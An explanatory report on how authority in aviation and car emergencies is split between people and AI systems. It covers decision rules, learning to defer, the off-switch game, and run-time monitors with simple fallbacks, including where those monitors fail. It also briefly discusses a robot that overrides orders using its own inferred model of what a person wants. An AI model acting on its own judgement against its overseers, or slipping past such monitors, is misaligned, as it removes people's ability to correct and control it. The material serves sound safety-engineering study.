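# When to confine, partner with or defer to AI in aviation and car emergencies

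## What are the three arrangements, and why do emergencies make the choice hard?

Modern aircraft and many new cars have automated systems that monitor for danger, advise the person at the controls and sometimes work the controls themselves. In an emergency, the system's choice can differ from the person's. For example, if smoke is spreading through an airliner's cabin, an AI copilot might recommend an airport fifteen minutes away with a long runway, while the captain wants to land on the short runway she can see below. Only one choice can be followed, and nobody can draw up a rule at that moment, so designers, airlines, carmakers and regulators have to settle beforehand whose decision stands, and for which parts of the emergency.

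One option is to confine the AI, which means letting it act or advise only within limits that something else enforces. In a cockpit, a machine-learned assistant might have no connection to the flight controls and suggest only airports that separate, conventional software has already checked for runway length. In a car, a self-driving feature might work only on mapped motorways, with separate software preventing its use elsewhere.

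A human and an AI can also partner. Both contribute to the task, each can challenge the other, and the human normally decides. A pilot and an assistant might work through the possible sources of the smoke together. In a car, a lane-keeping system might gently turn the steering wheel while the driver holds the wheel and can overpower the system.

Or the human can defer to the AI, so that the AI's decision stands when the two disagree. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System comes close to this, though it is conventional software. It takes over a fighter's flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with terrain, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), and does not wait for the pilot to agree. In Toyota's similar Guardian concept for cars, the driver steers, but a safety system, probably with machine-learned perception, can override the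 driver when it detects immediate danger.

These labels do not come from any standard, and they can overlap. Confinement concerns what the machine is able to do, while partnership and deference concern whose judgement wins. For example, an emergency brake that overrides the driver's pedal input may still be confined by having no access to the steering.

### How researchers have divided the roles

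Several published schemes resemble these arrangements, though none matches them exactly. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that is subservient, an equal partner or in charge, and proposes changing its role as its measured skill grows. The subservient AI carries out the requests of human supervisors. This protects less than confinement, because an obedient system will carry out a bad request that confinement would block no matter who made it.

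*Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo et al., 2025) proposes three roles for AI in vehicles. The Advisor gives alerts and suggestions but never operates the controls. The Co-Pilot adjusts steering, braking or speed, and the driver can override it at any time. The Guardian watches for life-threatening situations, such as a collision risk above 95%, and takes full control in them, against the driver's input if necessary. The Advisor and Co-Pilot are forms of partnership, while with the Guardian the driver defers to the AI. None of the roles corresponds to confinement. Because the Guardian is itself the safety governor, it is unclear what would limit the damage if its risk estimate were wrong.

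The evidence for the framework is thin so far. In an online survey about e-scooters with 473 valid responses, Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three roles in how useful or satisfying people rated them. The survey measured preferences, so it could not have shown which role prevents crashes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in simulators or on the road.

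The sharper disagreement is over whether the machine should ever be in charge. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, argue that it should not. They write about AI in general and take aviation as their model, with AI as the co-pilot and the human keeping final control and responsibility. They concede that a machine may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They still want the human in charge because a clear hierarchy shows who is accountable, and the accountable person then has a duty to weigh the best information and think through consequences in a messy world.

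Chignell and colleagues would let the human and the AI swap roles, depending on which is naturally in charge of the driving or flying, with the other as co-pilot. They also warn that experts who choose when to overrule a good model may make results worse overall, since they may not know when their own judgement is better. But their evidence comes largely from clinical prediction, where a doctor has time to think, so it is a weak guide to emergencies such as smoke in the cockpit. The accountability argument is also weaker when there is little time to act, because a driver with one second to respond can be blamed without having had any real control. Sellen and Horvitz raise that danger themselves when they note that people often take the blame for badly designed systems.

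Both camps could accept the distinction that the essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* draws between autonomy and capability. The essay, which is about software agents rather than vehicles, treats autonomy as a design decision and sets out five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every step, and a simple one can run alone on a narrow job. By the same reasoning, proof that an AI can land an aircraft would not settle whether it should be allowed to do so against the captain's wishes.

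### An emergency is several tasks

Deciding whether the human or the AI should yield is easier for each part of an emergency than for the emergency as a whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree within a single system, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and only then by the reliability of the automation and the harm its decisions and actions could cause.

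In the smoke example, one aircraft can use all three arrangements within a few minutes. The pilots first work in partnership with an imagined machine-learned assistant, which analyses information from conventional detectors and identifies a galley oven as the likely source. The cabin crew find the oven cold, and the pilots reject the diagnosis. For the landing, the assistant is confined to the airports on the checked list, and the captain chooses among them. Then, halfway down, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a real and conventional system, instructs the crew to climb because another aircraft is passing below. If the rule is that crews follow its instructions, the pilots defer to it and climb, although everything else about their situation makes them want to descend. This is still deference even though the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, because the system chose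 it.

A car can mix the arrangements in the same way. The driver shares the steering with a lane-centring feature that relies on machine-learned vision, and a separate conventional controller limits the force that feature can apply to the wheel. If the emergency braking system keeps braking even when the driver presses the accelerator, the driver defers to it on that one point.

Automation can also carry out many of the actions while people keep the important decision. On the Boeing 787, according to a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a small wind-driven turbine keeps the autopilot running after both engines fail, and the engines automatically try to relight. This conventional automation holds the aircraft steady, but the crew still have to work out where to come down if the engines don't restart.

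The National Academies committee reports that critics call scales of automation unscientific and say they fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that the scales give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that levels can change from moment to moment, and that designers have to make these choices anyway. The defenders seem to have the stronger case on design. Still, the stages are less separate than a four-part list suggests. A captain who accepts a wrong diagnosis can still choose her airport, but she will base that choice on the wrong diagnosis.

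### What an emergency changes

Partnership takes time, and a driver who spends two seconds weighing a machine's advice at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends that high-stakes expert work use the lowest level of autonomy, at which the agent does nothing until the user approves. That is sensible for work that can wait. The National Academies committee accepts that an AI system may have to carry out an action itself when time is too short, although its example is cybersecurity.

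If a partnership is used in normal conditions and another arrangement in emergencies, either the person or the machine has to make the switch. The National Academies committee cites a review of studies in which people generally did better, and were happier, when they set the level of automation themselves, though the research base is small. But people can become too busy to make the change, especially in an emergency. The machine can make the switch instead. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, if the driver ignores repeated alerts, the Advisor can give way to the Co-Pilot, and the Guardian can step in after that. But then who has authority depends on the system's estimate of the driver's state, which can be wrong.

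Emergencies can also make instruments unreliable. Ice can block an airspeed probe, and spray can obscure a camera's view. The human and the machine may then disagree because they are relying on different instruments, without either being able to identify which instrument has failed. Neither is a safe default, because a pilot in cloud cannot trust her sense of balance, and a machine-learned system may keep producing confident answers from bad data.

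Rare events are also hard for both people and AI. The National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. A machine-learned system has few examples of a rare event in its training data, and its evaluators have few cases on which to check it. People therefore know least about the situations in which the choice of arrangement matters most.

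The human may also be in poor condition to decide. On China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, a Boeing 747 lost an engine while its conventional autopilot was flying. In Sellen and Horvitz's account, reliance on the autopilot contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet out of control. Even a person with formal authority may freeze or pull the controls the wrong way when startled.

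Finally, nobody gets a second try in an emergency. A car can cause a crash behind it by braking hard for a shadow, or hit a pedestrian while waiting for the driver's consent to brake. Keeping the human in charge therefore has risks too, although it is sometimes treated as the cautious choice, and those risks have to be compared with the risks of letting the machine act.

### Why a cockpit is not a car

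An airliner normally has two trained pilots who have practised handling failures in simulators. They often have minutes to respond. An aircraft descending from 30,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 15 minutes to come down. A car has one driver, who may never have read the manual and usually has only seconds to react to a sudden hazard.

Training matters for the choice, according to Chignell and colleagues, because an expert can supervise a model and decide whether to accept its advice, while an ordinary user may lack the knowledge to judge it. Their supervision then offers little protection. By this reasoning, partnership suits a cockpit better than a car, at least when the disagreement is about something complicated.

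Motorists' attention is also a problem. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the main standard on driving automation, described how some Tesla drivers hung a counterweight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checked for their hands. Some left the driver's seat. An airline can discipline or retrain a pilot who behaves like that, but a carmaker mostly has to design cars to account for it.

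The contrast has exceptions, because the time and skill available depend more on the task than on the type of vehicle. A collision warning in flight leaves a crew only seconds, while a slowly overheating engine may give a driver several minutes.

### The SAE levels

For cars, the usual vocabulary is the six levels of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its full title is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

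| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human | Does not arise |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help on steering or speed | The human |
| 2 | Partial | The human, who watches the road while the feature handles steering and speed | The human, with or without warning |
| 3 | Conditional | The feature, within its operating domain | The human, after a takeover request |
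| 4 | High | The feature, within its operating domain | The feature |
| 5 | Full | The feature, wherever a human could drive | The feature |

The operating domain (in J3016, the "operational design domain") is the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which the manufacturer has designed a feature to work. The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving and must pay attention throughout, whereas from Level 3 the feature does all the driving while it is on. Wendling insists that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

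Wendling says a Level 3 car has to manage every time-critical situation itself and hand over control afterwards, because handing control to a person during one makes no sense. Unlike a Level 4 car, however, a Level 3 car cannot guarantee that it will reach safety alone. It may pull over if there is a hard shoulder, but it would be stuck if it failed on a bridge without one.

The levels still do not settle who yields in a disagreement. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a Level 0 car can have a brake that acts against its driver. A level applies to whichever feature is on at the time, not to the car, and it describes the role that the design assigns to a person, even if that person neglects it. Huang and colleagues similarly object that the levels establish who controls the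 vehicle but not how human and AI should work together from one moment to the next.

### Learned and conventional automation

Much of the experience behind these debates comes from conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers. Chignell and colleagues discuss TCAS as an example of AI, but it does not learn from data. A machine-learned system gets its behaviour from training examples, and Sellen and Horvitz point out that today's AI models are probabilistic and sometimes produce plausible but false output.

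Conventional systems can also be baffling. MITRE (2021) describes a study of the automated systems in the Boeing 727, 747, 757 and 777. The researchers counted the independent paths through the software and surveyed 93 pilots, who averaged 10,250 flying hours. The changes of automation mode with extremely high path counts were the ones that pilots found troublesome. Even experienced pilots had trouble with the complexity, but engineers could locate it by examining the program. Counting paths would reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a great many learned numbers and hardly at all on branches in the code.

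Findings about people therefore transfer fairly well from the older systems to the newer ones, since a startled pilot or an inattentive driver has the same limits whichever kind of software is running. Findings about reliability transfer much less well. Decades of TCAS operation can show whether crews will follow a machine's instruction under pressure, but a machine-learned adviser would need its own record of reliability to justify the same obedience.

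## How can one work out which arrangement suits a task?

For decades, engineers divided work between people and machines by listing what each did better. The best-known list, edited by Paul Fitts in 1951, gave judgement and improvisation as human strengths, and speed, force and tireless repetition as machine strengths. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two blunter methods. Designers either automated everything they could and left people the rest, or automated only where that cost less than employing someone. All three methods fix the division of work permanently. But a pilot may judge a fault better than the computer when she has ten minutes and worse when she has two seconds. Inagaki therefore asks who should do what and when, and argues that answering this takes calculation and experiment as well as general principles.

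### A rule for one alarm

Suppose an automated system raises an alarm, and then either the AI acts or the human decides. The alarm is real with probability *q* and otherwise false. If it is real, the human fails to prevent the harm with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*. If it is false, an unnecessary response can do harm, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow. The human causes such harm with probability *g* and the AI with probability *f*. Assume for now that the harm is equally bad in all four cases.

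If the human decides, the chance of harm after an alarm is *qh* + (1 − *q*)*g*. If the AI acts, it is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*. The AI should act when its total is the smaller one, which is when

*q*(*h* − *a*) > (1 − *q*)(*f* − *g*)

The left side is the harm the AI avoids in real emergencies, and the right side is the extra harm it does in false ones. If the AI is better in both, it should act however doubtful the alarm is. If it is better in real emergencies but worse in false ones, it should act only if *q* is above (*f* − *g*) / ((*h* − *a*) + (*f* − *g*)).

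A close precedent is the criterion in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. It weights the chances that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm by how good or bad the consequences would be and by how common failures are.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose a real emergency occurs in 1 of 100,000 operations, such as flights or car journeys. The system detects 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 other operations. Ten million operations will then include 100 real emergencies, 99 of which set off the alarm, and about 1,000 false alarms. So *q* is 99 out of roughly 1,100, or about 9%. About ten alarms in eleven are false because real emergencies are so rare, even though the detector would look excellent in a test.

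Suppose the AI fails in 2% of real emergencies (*a* = 0.02) and does harm in 1% of false ones (*f* = 0.01), while the human does no harm in false ones (*g* = 0). In a fast task, where the human has perhaps a second to react, she fails in 30% of real emergencies (*h* = 0.30). The threshold is then 3.4%, and 9% is well above that, so the AI should act. Over the ten million operations, the human would fail in about 30 real emergencies, while the AI would fail in 2 and do harm in 10 false ones, for a total of 12.

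In a slow task, the human has time to think and fails only 3% of the time (*h* = 0.03). The threshold rises to 50%, so the human should decide. She would fail about 3 times, while the AI would cause the same 12 harms as before. The AI is equally reliable in both tasks, so working out who should decide also requires measuring the human's reliability. With these numbers, the AI should act if the human would fail in more than about 12% of real emergencies.

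Most of the AI's harm in this example comes from false alarms, and confinement can reduce that harm. Suppose a separate controller caps the braking force, so that a false activation does harm 0.2% of the time instead of 1%. The AI's total then falls from 12 harms to 4. But weaker braking would probably make the AI fail in more real emergencies. If it fails in 5% of them, the total is 7, which is far better than the human's 30 in the fast task but worse than her 3 in the slow one.

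Assuming that people do no harm in false emergencies makes them look safer than they are. Every year, pilots abandon take-offs they should have continued and run off the end of the runway, according to Inagaki, who has modelled this decision in more detail.

### A take-off where authority changes hands

Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that the criterion from 2000 is based only on how accurate each party's decisions are, although speed may matter as much. In the rule above, time enters only through *h*. Inagaki's model includes time directly, with an engine failure during the take-off run as the example.

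The standard procedure depends on a speed called V1, which the crew know in advance. It varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1 the pilot should abandon the take-off, and from V1 onwards she should continue, climb and return for an emergency landing. She has only a second or two to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and close the throttles. Inagaki assumes that the alert can be false, that a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and that the pilot may hesitate because she can't tell which it is. He then compares the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer does.

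The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, it depends on the situation. So no single assignment is best for the whole take-off run, even though the run lasts under a minute and the decision is nominally the same throughout.

A better display may not remove the need to transfer authority to the computer. Conventional cockpits show "Engine failure", which the pilot has to translate into "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki proposed a display that would show "Go" or "Abort" instead, and he found mathematically that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display changed in some such way. But in an experiment he ran with two colleagues, the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when people and computer traded authority. The computer in this analysis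 is conventional, though the same reasoning would apply to a machine-learned one with its own error rates.

The simple rule leaves out the size of the harm because it is the same on both sides and cancels out. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to prefer the human. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) disagree in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. They sort tasks by risk and complexity, and want human oversight of every high-risk task, however simple. Their scheme also considers the type of task and the preferences of the people affected, but not the time available, so it would seem to require a human check on emergency braking. Their stronger argument is that an AI with a better average may still make rare and very harmful errors, and a person in the loop may catch some of them. Whether this makes oversight worthwhile depends on what else the person does to the AI's advice.

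### When is a human check worth having?

Suppose the AI advises and the human reviews the advice before anything happens. In a real emergency the advice is wrong with probability *a*. The human catches a share *v* of the wrong advice and puts it right. She also wrongly rejects a share *w* of the right advice, and then the harm occurs. The chance of failure with review is *a*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *a*)*w*, and this is lower than the AI's own failure rate only when

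*av* > (1 − *a*)*w*

With *a* = 0.02 and *v* = 0.5, *w* has to stay below about 1%. In 1,000 real emergencies, the AI gives wrong advice 20 times and right advice 980 times. The human prevents 10 failures by catching half of the wrong advice, but she causes 49 if she also rejects 5% of the right advice.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the human has fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule correct advice. The whole table is based on the assumption that the human catches half of the AI's errors.

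| Share of the AI's advice that is wrong | Share of right advice the human can reject before review does net harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

This underestimates how well people do when, for example, a captain turns down one suitable airport for another, since the captain has rejected right advice but lost nothing. It also overestimates how well they do when they notice that advice is wrong but don't know what to do instead.

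The condition also covers only real emergencies, but a reviewer can stop false activations too. In the earlier example, the AI did harm in 2 real emergencies and 10 false ones. A reviewer who prevented half of each would prevent harm in 6 cases, so she could reject up to about 6% of the AI's correct advice before review did more harm than good. Human review is therefore most useful when false alarms cause most of the harm and there is time for review.

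Much depends on what happens if the human does nothing. If the AI needs her approval, silence counts as rejection, so *w* rises sharply when she is busy or startled. Letting the AI act unless she vetoes it within a few seconds keeps *w* down, but she will also let more wrong advice through. Inagaki describes a computer simulation that compared these designs for an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. The version with a time-limited veto finished the work fastest on average. A third version, in which the computer acted first and informed the operators afterwards, put the least mental load on them, so the best design depended on whether the designers cared more about time or workload.

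### What happened when people and AI worked together

Researchers have tested human review many times, though mostly in calmer settings than emergencies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is what partnership means here.

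On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The condition above would predict this if people often reject good advice. For example, suppose an AI fails 2% of the time and a human 10%. If the human catches half of the AI's errors but rejects 5% of its correct advice, the pair will fail about 6% of the time, which is better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

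The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, which would mean a higher *v* and a lower *w* in the condition.

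Most of those systems predated generative AI, which produces text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the analysis for generative systems, with the same pattern of results. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations trailed whichever of the human or the AI did better alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier, conventional analysis makes the main result easier to believe.

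The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance. The newer finding gives some support to choosing an arrangement for each part of an emergency, although Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed from the others in other ways.

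It is uncertain how much of this applies to a cockpit or a car. Many of the participants were students or paid online workers, and the 2024 analysis did not test the effect of time pressure. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Still, the results seem enough to reject the common assumption that adding a human to a good AI must be at least as safe as using the AI alone. They do not justify removing a skilled pilot from a slow decision, which she may well make better than the AI.

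### Letting the machine choose which cases to pass on

The rule assigns a whole type of task to one party. A branch of machine learning called learning to defer aims to improve on this by assigning each case separately. In that literature, "defer" means that the model passes a case to a human, who then decides. This report uses "defer to AI" for the reverse, where the AI decides.

In older methods, a model passed on any case it was not confident enough about, regardless of who would receive it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that this can be a mistake, using the example of a hypothetical model that is poor at recognising an unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor who would receive such cases is even worse at recognising them, the model should give its own uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore trained their model to minimise the errors of the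 whole system, including the human's.

The researchers tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second computer model playing the human. In one test, this simulated human had extra information, but the researchers made it unreliable for one group of people, so that it was less accurate overall than the first model. The best combinations of the two still beat either one alone, because the first model had learned to pass the simulated human more cases from the group it handled well. So a person who is less accurate on average can still be worth including in a task, provided that the cases she handles well can be identified in advance.

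*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the exact condition for deferring in the simplest case, where all errors are equally bad. The model should defer to the human when, given the model's input, the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The paper also gives a method for training the model's answers and its deferral decisions together. A model of limited size can then defer the cases the human handles well and use its capacity for the rest.

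In one of their tests, which involved labeling small pictures, the researchers simulated a typical human from the recorded answers of online workers. The simulated human was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%. The model answered about half of the pictures itself and got 99.2% of those right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recounts how researchers have since extended the approach to several experts, which would suit a cockpit with two pilots.

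For emergencies, this suggests a system that acts on its own when the danger is clear and consults the human about unusual cases. A car's takeover request is a deferral of this kind. But handing over a case takes time, and the less time the human has left, the less likely they are to be right. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can include a penalty for consulting the expert, so a designer could in principle represent the delay. A more serious difficulty is that the system needs examples of how people decide in the relevant cases, and rare emergencies supply few. It also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, which bad sensor data can prevent.

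### When the machine may have the wrong aim

A second body of theory drops the assumption made so far that the human and the machine have the same goal and differ only in how reliably they achieve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, considers a robot that aims to do what a person would like but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person stop it.

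In the smoke example from the previous section, suppose an AI copilot is considering a turn towards the long runway fifteen minutes away. There is a 60% chance that the turn fits the captain's aim and is worth 10 units. There is a 40% chance that it doesn't, perhaps because she knows of a passenger who needs a hospital near the other airport, and is worth −10. Turning at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI lets the captain decide and she always knows which case it is, the turn goes ahead only when it fits her aim, so the average is 6. The AI therefore has a reason to accept her veto, even though its plan was more likely to be right than wrong.

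This advantage depends on the captain being a reasonably good judge of her own aims and on the machine being uncertain whether the turn is right. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, the value of asking her drops from 6 to 4, and at 40% it drops to 2, which is no better than acting at once. If the machine were certain that the turn was right, asking her would add no value.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues follow up the first point by comparing a robot that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants and then acts on that. Because people make mistakes, the second robot can serve them better. But it can go badly wrong if its model of the person leaves out something she cares about, and the researchers conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience.

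These are mathematical models, not tests of vehicles. They do identify a reason to keep the human in charge even if she is no more accurate than the AI, which is that the AI may not know what she wants. That reason is stronger for some tasks than others. Hardly any driver wants to hit a pedestrian, so an emergency braking system would gain little by asking, and a one-second delay would do far more harm than the answer would do good. A captain choosing an airport has to weigh smoke, weather, medical help and runway length against each other. An AI could predict each of these well and still weigh them differently from her, and there are usually minutes in which to ask her.

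### What the rule leaves out

The most dangerous omission is that the human and the AI may fail together. In the condition for useful review, *v* is the share of the AI's errors that the human catches, and her general skill may be a poor guide to it. Suppose a captain would spot 90% of wrong recommendations in a simulator, where the errors are random. If the AI is wrong because an iced-up probe is feeding both of them the same false airspeed, she may spot only 10%. With *a* = 0.02, she could then reject no more than 0.2% of the right advice before her review did net harm. Chignell and colleagues observe that people and AI models tend to make different kinds of error, which is encouraging for partnership, but this has to be checked for each emergency. Independent instruments may raise *v* more than extra training would.

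The probabilities are also unknown, and errors in them can change the answer. In the fast task above, the AI should act if 1 operation in 10,000 produces a false alarm, but the human should decide if the true figure is 3 in 10,000. Raising the harm from false activations from 1% to 3% also reverses the answer. Engineers estimating the rates of very rare events could easily be out by a factor of three. It makes sense to work out how wrong each number would have to be to change the decision, and to focus on improving the estimates with the smallest margin. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, which a designer might prefer when the estimates are little better than guesses.

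The numbers also change once the system is in service. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that nobody can judge an AI's outputs in isolation, because people respond to them and those responses affect what happens next. A driver who has seen ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms, which raises *w*. A pilot who relies on a good system may check it less, which lowers *v*, and may lose practice, which raises *h*.

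Bajcsy and Fisac would also exclude some harms from the averaging. They treat a person's critical needs as constraints that the system must satisfy for any conceivable human behaviour, and preferences as things to trade off. This is an argument for confinement, because a limit on the AI's actions can hold even when nobody knows *q*. They acknowledge that planning for the worst conceivable behaviour has often made automated systems too cautious, and in an emergency too much caution can be fatal.

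Harms are seldom equal, either, so one can multiply each side of the rule by the severity of its harm. If failing in a real emergency is 20 times as bad as a false activation, because one kills a pedestrian and the other dents a bumper, the threshold for the slow task drops from 50% to about 5%, and the AI should act after all. If a false activation is five times as bad, say because it causes a pile-up on a motorway, the threshold for the fast task rises from 3.4% to about 15%, and the human should decide. Chignell and colleagues note that people disagree about how bad different kinds of error are, so two careful analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

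Finally, the rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them or who agreed to the risk. An airline pilot accepts a machine's authority as part of her job and trains for it, but a driver may not learn that his car can overrule him until it does. Afroogh and colleagues allow people's preferences to outweigh measured performance, which seems reasonable when only the person choosing is at risk but is harder to defend on a public road. A driver who insists on keeping control in a task where he fails 30% of the time imposes most of that risk on pedestrians who had no say.

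## How is an AI confined, and how does confinement fail?

Confinement can work without good estimates of how often alarms are false, but only if designers put the limits in the right place.

The simplest way to confine an AI is to let it advise but not act. This protects people only if they can recognise bad advice, which a pilot with two seconds to respond can hardly do.

If the AI operates a control, designers can set an authority limit, which caps how far, how fast or how often it may move that control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to enforce a cap, called a clamping function. It passes commands within the permitted range unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest permitted value. If a lane-keeping system may turn the wheel by 3 degrees and commands 10, the wheel turns 3. Ten of these turns can still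 add up to 30 degrees unless another limit covers the total.

Designers can also restrict the operating domain, for instance by area, height or speed. The German Aerospace Center's study of low-flying cargo drones used a geofence, a boundary on the map. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, says that if a drone crosses the boundary, a separate system ends the flight to keep the drone from flying over a populated area. A passenger airliner cannot safely end its flight this way.

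### A monitor with a simple fallback

A run-time monitor can give the AI much more freedom, because it intervenes only when the AI's next action would leave no safe way out. The classic design, the Simplex architecture from the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback controller that they can. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a monitor that predicts, at each moment, the state that the proposed command would produce. The monitor passes the command on if that state is safe and otherwise sends the fallback's command.

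Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The fallback is full braking, which slows the car by 8 metres a second every second, so the car needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks.

At 30 metres from the lorry, the learned controller outputs a command to hold the car's speed. The monitor predicts that the car will be 28 metres away at the next check, which leaves enough room to stop, so it passes the command. The same happens at 28 metres. At 26 metres the controller outputs the same command, but the monitor predicts a distance of 24 metres, which is too short to stop in. It rejects the command, the fallback brakes, and the car stops a metre from the lorry.

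The check is whether the car can still stop, because waiting for contact would be too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet but certainly will. Engineers can work out in advance which states a vehicle can recover from, but this becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the fallback at each check, which is easier but depends on predicting the vehicle's motion accurately. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may have to end in a circle that it can keep flying safely.

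The system also needs a rule for giving control back. If the fallback returns control as soon as the car is safe, the learned controller may head for the lorry again, and control will switch back and forth between the two. The US Air Force's conventional ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, prevents this by continuing its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The standards body ASTM International made this architecture the basis of an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may apply to parts of crewed aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise it, the standard requires a monitor that can detect the AI's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe wherever the AI is to operate. If either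 is missing for some speed or height, the designers have to build it or forbid the AI to operate there. The monitor and fallback must also meet the level of assurance that the AI's job demands, even though the AI itself does not.

One of the ASTM standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a separate recovery function takes over. The pilot, as a second backup, can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. The standard also allows the monitored party to be a human, as in Auto GCAS, where software checks the pilot's flying.

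### How much does the monitor add?

If an AI and its backup each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, they are likely to fail together more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this happens with two complex systems. Some situations are harder than others, and one that causes the first system to fail is more likely to cause the second to fail too.

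One solution is to keep the monitor so simple that it might contain no dangerous faults. An assessor then estimates the probability *m* that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a dangerous failure, rather than how often the monitor fails. If the main system violates a safety requirement at rate *r*, violations get past the monitor at a rate of at most *rm*.

A violation can get through only if the main system fails and the monitor is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which a faulty monitor misses every violation. Whether the monitor has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing it doesn't help predict whether the main system will fail in the next hour. Because the two are independent, the assessor can multiply their probabilities.

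For example, suppose the main system violates a safety requirement once in 10,000 flight hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty. Violations then get past the monitor at most once in 10 million hours. That is still 100 times too often if each violation would be catastrophic, since aviation's usual standard for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours.

Parts that the two systems share can make both fail together, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term *s* for them, which makes the bound *s* + *rm*. If one airspeed probe feeds both systems and misleads both once in a million hours, the bound becomes eleven times as high. A second probe might then help, but making the monitor ten times more trustworthy would barely lower the bound.

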